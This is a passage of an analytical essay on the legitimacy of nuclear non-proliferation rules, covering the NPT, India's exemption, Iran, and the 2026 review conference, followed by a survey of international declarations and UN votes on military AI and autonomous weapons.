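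The effects of the sanctions laws are hard to separate from those of the suppliers' guidelines, which appeared in the same few years, and of growing NPT membership, because there were so few new programmes to study. Miller's argument also implies that sanctions do little once a determined government has started a programme. His dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, allows an exception for states that depend on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, which describes Taiwan well.

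In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Gibbons used interviews and archives to study why Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All four hesitated for years. Japan ratified in 1976, Indonesia in 1979 and Egypt in 1981, and Cuba acceded in 2002. Gibbons sorted states by how closely they were tied to the American-led order. She expected that ordinary diplomacy would be enough for the closest states, that others would need rewards or personal appeals from leaders, and that hostile states might face coercion. She concluded that American influence explained the four states' decisions better than security concerns, the treaty's fairness or domestic economics did. Her choice of cases partly avoids the selection problem, because these states were not certain to join, but four cases cannot show how common this pattern was.

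Gibbons describes coercion as rare. In the roundtable by Craig and colleagues, Miller replies that much of what she calls persuasion looks like coercion to him. The United States and Canada, for example, implied that Japan's nuclear supplies would be at risk if it did not ratify. Even a friendly appeal from a president may carry an unspoken threat. Michal Onderco adds that Gibbons's archival evidence is mainly American and often lacks the view of the countries under pressure. This makes it harder to tell pressure from choice, because an official who reports persuading Japan or Indonesia may not know what those governments would have done anyway.

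### The states that built the bomb, and the exemption for India

Israel never joined the NPT, and the United States stopped pressing it to join. In September 1969 Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately agreed that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. In an article discussed by several reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68*, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found similar American arrangements with South Africa and Pakistan. They see these deals as a continuation of non-proliferation policy, because a hidden arsenal is less likely than an open one to provoke the neighbours. Nuti reads them as evidence that Cold War priorities came first. Both readings can be true, but a state that kept its bomb in return for staying quiet about it had still escaped the main rule.

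India openly received the most generous treatment. The suppliers' 1992 condition had shut it out of most nuclear trade, and by the 2000s its reactors were short of uranium. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh full cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. Bush's administration saw India as a partner against a rising China and a large market. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. It also reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not have to join the NPT, limit its arsenal or stop making plutonium for weapons.

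The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, had to approve the exemption, and any of its 45 members could block it. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted the exemption to end if India tested again and to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. After two rounds of talks in Vienna and calls from senior American officials to the reluctant governments, the group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008 without making either condition explicit. The decision opened nuclear trade to India, which kept its nuclear weapons.

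India's 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules brought more of its reactors under inspection, which decades of refusing to trade had not achieved. But it also showed members of the NPT that a large enough country could stay out of the treaty and eventually get the trade that they had given up weapons to obtain. The United States had been able to force Taiwan to close a research reactor because Taiwan depended on it, but in 2008 it wanted good relations with India at least as much as India wanted American nuclear fuel.

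Pakistan asked for the same terms, and the United States refused. China then agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, saying that an agreement it made before joining the suppliers' group covered them. Other members objected, but the sale went ahead. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China opposed it on the ground that India had not signed the NPT.

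## The dispute over whether the nuclear rules are legitimate, 1995–2026

American pressure kept South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, but that doesn't show that the United States and the Soviet Union had a right to decide who could have them. When a few states make rules for everyone, they can defend doing so on four grounds: the others consented, the rules prevent a catastrophe no country should be free to risk, the others had a fair part in making the rules, or the rule-makers took on duties in return. Governments and scholars have defended the nuclear rules on all four.

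### Consent and the extension of 1995

A state that ratifies a treaty also accepts the treaty's procedure for later decisions, and it can usually withdraw. If the other parties follow that procedure and reach a decision the state dislikes, it cannot easily complain that they have bound it against its will.

The NPT's first term ran out in 1995, and the parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers and most Western governments wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed renewable 25-year periods, which would have given non-nuclear states a regular chance to review progress on disarmament before renewing their own promise.

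More than a hundred of the 178 parties co-sponsored a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension, so it had majority support before the conference made its decision. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would show how many countries disagreed. On 11 May the conference adopted, without a vote, a text recording that a majority supported indefinite extension. It also adopted political commitments, including commitments to complete a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996 and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. To win over the Arab states, the United States, Russia and Britain also sponsored a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

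Critics said much of this consent was not free. American diplomats had lobbied governments for two years. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, who had favoured a 25-year extension, resigned when his government moved to the American position. A country that left the treaty in protest would also have lost access to nuclear trade and alarmed its neighbours. But pressure does not explain the whole majority. Canada, Australia and Japan wanted a permanent treaty for their own security. So did South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs a few years earlier and proposed many of the accompanying commitments.

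The more serious complaint is about what happened afterwards. The extension was legally unconditional, but many governments had accepted it because of the promises attached to it. The test ban has never taken effect, and the promised Middle East zone does not exist. The 2015 review conference failed because the United States would not accept a plan for a conference on the zone. In 2026 the parties could not even agree on a text that would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, according to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026). An early draft had included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists that principle among the deletions. The minority of 1995 is still legally bound, but it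 has good reason to say that it did not get what it was offered.

### India's protest at the test ban

Consent cannot justify imposing a rule on a state that refuses it. Negotiators in Geneva faced this problem in 1996 while finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign the text as it stood. She argued that it set no date for disarmament and let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that fell short of a nuclear explosion.

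Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test, so they insisted that the treaty take effect only after those three countries had ratified it. An earlier formula would have required ratification by the countries hosting the treaty's monitoring stations, but India had withdrawn its stations. The final text instead required ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations, including India. If the treaty had not taken effect after three years, the states that had ratified it could meet to decide on "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification.

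India protested that no one could make a sovereign state's ratification a condition for the treaty's entry into force after that state had refused to ratify. This was a weak legal argument, because the clause placed no duty on India and only delayed other states' duties. India had a much stronger complaint about pressure. It would be blamed for blocking a treaty that nearly every other government wanted, and it could not know what "measures" the others might later have in mind.

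India blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, ratify it. This clause gave India a veto and has since frustrated the governments that insisted on it. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

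Countries have followed the ban on nuclear testing more widely than they have ratified the treaty. India tested five devices in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium, which it has kept. Since that month only North Korea has announced a nuclear test, although the United States accused China at the 2026 review conference of carrying one out in 2020. India and the United States follow the ban though neither has ratified the treaty, and either government could decide to test again.

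### Preventing a catastrophe

The American law professor Andrew Guzman made a general case for overriding refusals in *Against Consent* (2012). A government normally accepts a new rule only if the rule leaves it no worse off. A country that would lose from a rule will therefore refuse it, even if the rule would greatly benefit the world, unless the others compensate it. If it knows how much they want its agreement, it can hold out for more. As a result, the law tends to stay as it is, even when the existing situation is disastrous. Guzman wanted states to make more use of lawmaking that does not need every country's agreement, for example through international organisations, without abolishing consent.

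The argument is particularly persuasive for nuclear weapons. A state that builds a bomb puts its neighbours at risk without their consent. If a rule against the bomb needs the builder's agreement, the law favours the builder's freedom over its neighbours' safety. The Security Council acted on similar reasoning when it imposed Resolution 1540 on every country in 2004.

In practice, the results are less encouraging when governments find consent too slow. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), the lawyer Nico Krisch found that formal international law had largely kept its consent rule, while much of the real decision-making had moved to informal groups and to measures that powerful states took on their own. Weaker countries have even less say in these than at a treaty conference. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American sanctions laws fit this description well. A government persuaded by Guzman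 might hope to transfer decisions to an international organisation, but reactor suppliers could end up making them instead.

The argument also assumes that the rule makes a catastrophe less likely. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz disputed this in 1981, suggesting that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might reduce war because nuclear-armed states are afraid to fight one another. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations make mistakes, so each new arsenal adds chances for an accident or an unauthorised launch. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Even if that number is a guess, governments do not need to be certain of a danger this large before trying to limit it.

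If the danger of nuclear weapons justifies imposing the rule on countries without their consent, though, it also justifies limits on existing arsenals. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A government that defends the rule this way has to explain why limits on its own weapons should still require its consent.

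### What the war did to Iran's place in the treaty

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, so it has consented to the treaty's basic rule. The dispute is over who may enforce the rule and by what means. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. The two countries began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

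The attackers could make a serious case for preventive force. According to an EU statement to the IAEA board, Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% in June 2025. That is a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons, and the American delegate to the 2026 review conference said it had no civilian purpose. The Security Council might never have authorised force, because Russia or China could have vetoed it. If Iran was about to build a bomb, waiting for authorisation could have given it time to finish.

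The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a nuclear weapon. The states that judged the danger were also those that wanted to attack, and one of them, Israel, has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a remedy in 2004. A government that wanted to use force preventively would present its evidence to the Security Council and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards, with penalties if its case proved false. If the Council was deadlocked, a coalition of democracies could give permission. Israel and the United States submitted to no such check.

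The bombing damaged Iran's facilities and left inspectors knowing much less about its nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the first attacks. By late February 2026 it had let inspectors into each of the undamaged sites at least once, but not into the bombed ones. In a letter of 2 February, Iran told the agency that threats and acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By September the agency had known nothing about the condition or location of the highly enriched uranium for more than a year.

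The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". Their statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), adds that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They have the better legal case, because Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force for as long as Iran is a party to the NPT, and physical impossibility excuses Iran from admitting inspectors only while access really is impossible. The statement does not mention that access had become dangerous because of attacks by the air forces of one of the treaty's enforcers and of a state outside the treaty.

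On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China have vetoes and say the board's decision has no legal basis. In 2006, by contrast, a similar report led to a series of resolutions that ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not.

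Iran is still a member of the treaty, but in September its lawmakers submitted a bill to leave it (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). In October the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that Iran had kept its obligations since 1970 and had been attacked anyway (Sputnik Iran, *بقائی*, 2026). On 23 November he said the government had not decided to withdraw (Sputnik, *伊朗外交部*, 2026). The secretary of Iran's national security council, Mohsen Rezaei, had said Iran might withdraw if the attacks resumed.

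The two bombing campaigns against Iran would probably count as the "extraordinary events" that the treaty's withdrawal clause requires. The IAEA's findings contradict Baghaei's claim that Iran has fully complied with the treaty. Yet other governments considering whether membership makes them safer will notice that Iran was bombed while North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, was not.

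### A fair part in making the rules

Buchanan and Keohane set out a wider test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Under this test, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and have no large gap between its declared aims and its conduct. Outsiders can judge whether it meets these standards only if it gives them reliable information and lets them challenge both its performance and its goals. Buchanan and Keohane thought the consent of states was not enough, since a weak country may have no real choice and a dictator's signature is little evidence of what the population wants. They also rejected global democracy as a standard, because no world electorate exists.

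The NPT does well on consent, because nearly every democracy belongs to it, and on benefits, because no one has proposed an alternative with comparable membership. It does worse on information, because the nuclear powers mainly report on themselves. There is also a wide gap between the treaty's aims and the nuclear powers' conduct on disarmament.

India is the large democracy that never consented to the nuclear rules. After its 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended them in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He wrote that the established nuclear powers kept their weapons because they believed deterrence made them secure, and that many of their allies enjoyed the same protection. India had two nuclear-armed neighbours and no such ally. He saw no reason why deterrence, if it worked for the West, should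 not work for India. He argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent, so the world could either disarm without discrimination or accept that India had the same right to security as others.

Singh was right that a cut-off date of 1 January 1967 does not reflect any difference in need or responsibility. But his argument would allow almost any threatened country to build a bomb, and Pakistan could use it word for word. An unequal rule that allows five countries to keep arsenals may be safer than an equal rule that allows fifty. The reply to Singh has to be that the division reduces danger and is temporary, so the case against him depends heavily on the nuclear powers' record on disarmament. India itself did not insist on equality in 2008, when it accepted an exemption from the suppliers' rules that Pakistan could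 not get.

Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) suggests that the NPT's two classes are normal in the history of international law. It describes a "legalised hegemony" that the great powers established at Vienna in 1815 and again at San Francisco in 1945, where the founders of the UN gave five countries permanent seats and vetoes. Smaller states recognised these privileges because they expected some order in return. Simpson distinguishes equality before the law from equality in making it, and smaller states have given up mainly the second. He also describes how the same system treats some governments as outlaws and denies them protections that other states enjoy. This history does not show that the NPT's classes are fair, and the smaller powers at San Francisco accepted the veto partly because the alternative was no organisation at all.

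### The review conference of 2026

The parties to the NPT met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. Every state at the conference could speak, propose text and block consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that all the parties had found the process transparent and inclusive.

Influence over the text was far less equal. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Successive drafts dropped criticism of the modernisation of nuclear forces, references to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, quoted by InDepthNews (2026),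 said that the result "conveys the sense that it was written by the nuclear-armed States".

Other countries did get some of what they wanted in the draft final document. The United States tried to delete the draft's support for the test-ban treaty, but the large majority of countries that favour the treaty kept it in. The draft would also have set up structured discussions of the nuclear powers' own reports at the next conference, which is close to what Buchanan and Keohane ask for. None of this took effect, because the conference was the third in a row that failed to agree on a final document.

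The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on including it, but Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer mentioned the attacks on its nuclear sites. An earlier version had noted "grave concerns" about those attacks, and the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) describes how the American delegation opposed that passage. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the text.

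Iran may not have been the only reason the conference failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause but says another dispute might have wrecked the conference anyway. Russia had already objected to passages on North Korea and on the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupies. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming the failure on the sentence about Iran hides the weaknesses of the draft itself.

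The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) warns against judging the conference by its failure to agree on a document, since a very large share of the members showed real commitment to the treaty. That is fair, but this commitment cannot remove the bias in the consensus rule. Although every country has the same veto, the rule favours those content with the existing situation. A failed conference changes no one's legal duties, so the non-nuclear states remain under inspection and the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

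### Duties in return

An unequal rule can still be fair if the states it favors give something in return. In the NPT, the main thing the nuclear powers give is the promise in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament. According to this argument, if they do not keep that promise, they lose the right to demand that other states keep theirs.

The International Court of Justice strengthened this argument on 8 July 1996, in an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons requested by the UN General Assembly. The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty "to pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament. The text of Article VI refers only to pursuing negotiations. Christopher Ford, an American official, argued in a 2007 analysis that the article requires only a sincere attempt, because no state can guarantee that a negotiation will succeed.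 Ford's reading is closer to the text and to the drafting history, in which Mexico and Sweden asked for firmer commitments and did not get them. The Court's opinion carries authority but is not binding.

The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but by seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, it declined to decide whether a state could use them lawfully when its survival was at stake. It also found that customary international law did not ban them. Many General Assembly resolutions had condemned nuclear weapons, but the judges did not accept these as proof of a shared belief that the weapons were illegal, because a substantial group of states relied on deterrence.

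In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, asked the International Court of Justice to enforce the duty to disarm. It sued all nine nuclear-armed states, though only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued that the duty was now part of customary law. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because, it ruled, no legal dispute had existed when they began. Another casting vote decided the British case. The Court has still not decided whether the duty to disarm binds states outside the treaty.

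The nuclear powers' best defence is the number of weapons they have dismantled. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. They also accepted further political commitments at later review conferences. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) lists these as 13 practical steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010. Also in 2010, the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

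New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to respect its limits for another year, and at the review conference Russia and China urged the United States to consider the offer. President Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included China. China, which has just over 600 warheads, has refused to take on what it regards as the responsibility of the two larger powers. The expiry left Washington and Moscow with no binding limits on their arsenals (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). It is difficult to call this a good-faith pursuit of disarmament, though each government can point to another that would not negotiate on its terms.

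Yet non-nuclear states benefit from the treaty even if the nuclear powers never disarm. Brazil and Argentina, for example, are each safer because the other does not build nuclear weapons. For most members this is probably the larger benefit, and it helps explain why three failed conferences and decades of complaints about Article VI have not led to a wave of withdrawals. It justifies non-nuclear states in holding one another to the rule, but does much less to justify enforcement by the five states that are exempt from it. Nakamitsu told those five in May that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs.

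### The ban treaty

In 2017 the non-nuclear states took the lead in writing nuclear rules, as the nuclear-armed states usually had. On 7 July, after two rounds of talks at the UN, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans all its parties from possessing, testing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part.

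Radiation and climate effects from a nuclear war would reach countries that had no part in it, so Austria, Mexico and the treaty's other leading supporters argued that nuclear weapons were not only the concern of the governments that owned them. Nuclear powers had used much the same reasoning to stop other countries from acquiring the weapons.

The United States, Britain and France replied that day that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They said their legal obligations would not change and they would reject any claim that the treaty reflected or contributed to customary law. Their position was legally sound, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. By objecting immediately and openly, they also positioned themselves as persistent objectors in case a customary rule ever formed. India had invoked the same principle of consent against the test-ban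 clause in 1996. A government that relies on this principle to reject a rule written by 122 countries must, in fairness, also accept it as an objection to rules written by two or five.

Critics of the ban treaty rightly point out that the countries that negotiated it had no nuclear weapons to give up and were asking others to give up theirs. The two superpowers did something similar in 1968, when they asked other countries to renounce the bomb without giving up anything they wanted themselves. The ban treaty at least sets the same rule for everyone who joins. In October 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, urging them to withdraw. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but it has not eliminated any warheads.

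### The great powers as managers

Hedley Bull offered a defence of unequal power in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that does not depend on equal sacrifice. He argued that a great power is more than a strong state. Others must also recognise it as having special rights and duties, and its own leaders must accept that it has them. Great powers can keep order by controlling crises between themselves and by using their influence over smaller countries, and everyone benefits if they do this well. In return they have to adjust their own policies to that responsibility and meet some of the other states' demands for change. They should also avoid spelling out their privileges too openly, since smaller countries resent it. By 1980 Bull thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were failing in these duties, and he published an article called *The Great Irresponsibles?*

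The presidents of the United States, China and Russia claimed such a role when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Vladimir Putin spoke of their "joint responsibility for maintaining international peace", and Xi Jinping recalled their victory in the Second World War. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no limits on their arsenals and agreed on no steps towards setting any.

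By Bull's standard the dialogue is worth having, because a war between these three would be worse than any bomb a smaller country might build. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine were not part of the meeting, although its outcome could affect their security. In the same statement the three presidents criticised the International Criminal Court, which is seeking Putin's arrest, and said that state officials should be immune from its prosecutions.

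## Declarations on military AI, 2023 to early 2026

Governments had been trying to agree on rules for military AI for nearly four years when Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in November 2026. The United States wrote a declaration and invited others to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits, while Austria, Mexico and others took the question to the UN. Nearly all the resulting texts are political commitments or recommendations. Countries faced no penalty for refusing them, so support for them gives some idea of how many states will follow such rules by choice.

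### The American declaration

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. Much of it came from existing Pentagon policy. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* quotes Bonnie Jenkins, then the department's under secretary for arms control, inviting all states to join in "implementing international norms". American diplomats consulted other governments, revised the text and relaunched it that November.

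The revised declaration lists ten measures. It says armed forces should review whether their AI systems comply with international law and have senior officials oversee the systems with the most serious consequences. They should also train personnel not to trust a machine's output too readily, test systems throughout their working life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Military AI should operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control", according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

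The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy doesn't ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Governments decide for themselves what counts as appropriate oversight and don't have to report what they have done. The February 2023 version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 text left this out.

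By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The State Department listed 58 a year later. Most were American allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, though a few, such as Malawi and Liberia, had little military AI to regulate. Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* notes that China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, and so did India. The endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups, so the declaration led to some cooperation, but none of the United States' main military rivals had joined.

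### Three summits, with fewer powers at each

The conference in The Hague was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea, neither of them a great power, hosted it and wanted a text that both the United States and China could accept.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
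| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The Call to Action was very general. Governments pledged to use military AI in line with their international obligations and encouraged one another to write national strategies. Russia was not invited, and Israel attended but did not sign.

The Seoul text was more specific and called for human control over the actions that inform and carry out decisions to use nuclear weapons, much as the American draft of February 2023 had done. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text. Two months later, Xi accepted a narrower version of this principle in a private meeting with President Joe Biden, so China probably did not object to human control itself.

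At A Coruña, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. It set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and risk assessments. Governments were also to share information on how they oversee such weapons, where national security allowed. REAIM (2026) presented the declaration as a step towards putting the two earlier documents into practice. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign (Waldersee, 2026).

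The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsing states, of which only Britain, France and Pakistan were nuclear-armed. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, observed that this was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported, and thought it unclear whether there would be another summit. Support may have declined partly because each text was more detailed than the last and asked more of governments. But even the principles agreed at A Coruña were voluntary and let governments withhold whatever they considered sensitive.

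### Votes in the General Assembly

Austria proposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, and similar resolutions followed each year. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution on military AI in general. In 2025 Mexico proposed one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

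| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 (committee vote) | 164–5–8 | India, Russia | China, Israel, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | North Korea, Russia | China, India, Israel |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China |
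| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China, India, Pakistan |

India opposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and abstained on the second, but in 2025 it neither opposed nor abstained. The United States moved in the opposite direction. Under Biden, it supported the autonomous weapons resolutions and the 2024 resolution on military AI, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. Under Trump, it voted against the 2025 resolutions on both subjects. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the 2025 votes. Reports by Computer Weekly for 2023 and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) cover earlier positions on autonomous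 weapons.

These resolutions asked for very little. The 2025 resolution on military AI set up informal discussions in Geneva, which the Dutch delegate described as part of a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint. Russia still objected. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use and exaggerated the risks of AI, which he said could make weapons more accurate. He also complained that it endorsed the REAIM summits, which he called non-inclusive.

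Iran abstained and raised an objection familiar from the nuclear debates. Its delegate said that all states had a right to develop new technologies, that a few countries must not monopolise them, and that the word "responsible" was ambiguous and could be used to restrict them. The objection was partly self-interested, because Iran makes and exports military drones, but the NPT gives governments reason to worry about a standard that the most advanced states help to write and others then have to meet. The objection is weakened here because the resolution denied no technology to anyone and more than sixty countries had co-sponsored it.

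### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations on a possible treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2014 its members began discussing autonomous weapons, which the UN describes as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The convention's 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

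In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to write the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. The group's Dutch chairman later told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN Transcripts, 2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreed definition of these weapons a first step towards treaty talks.

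The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that supported or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding protocol.

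The talks ended early on 21 November. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni has a point, since the earlier mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the same governments can block a binding protocol again in 2028.

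States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. Members of the resulting treaties destroyed many stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. They would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way.

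### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has two sentences on military AI. In the first, they agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the second, they stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the point about nuclear weapons.

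The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise. In a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, they committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. A program that analyses radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles helps to inform the decision, so the 2022 promise requires people to stay involved at that stage as well as in the final order. The Lima wording does not mention that earlier stage, so it would be satisfied even if a president had only four minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning.

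In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, the other two recognised nuclear powers. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to at their summit in California the previous November. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a report published around that time, found that all five recognised nuclear powers were paying more attention to AI in their command systems.

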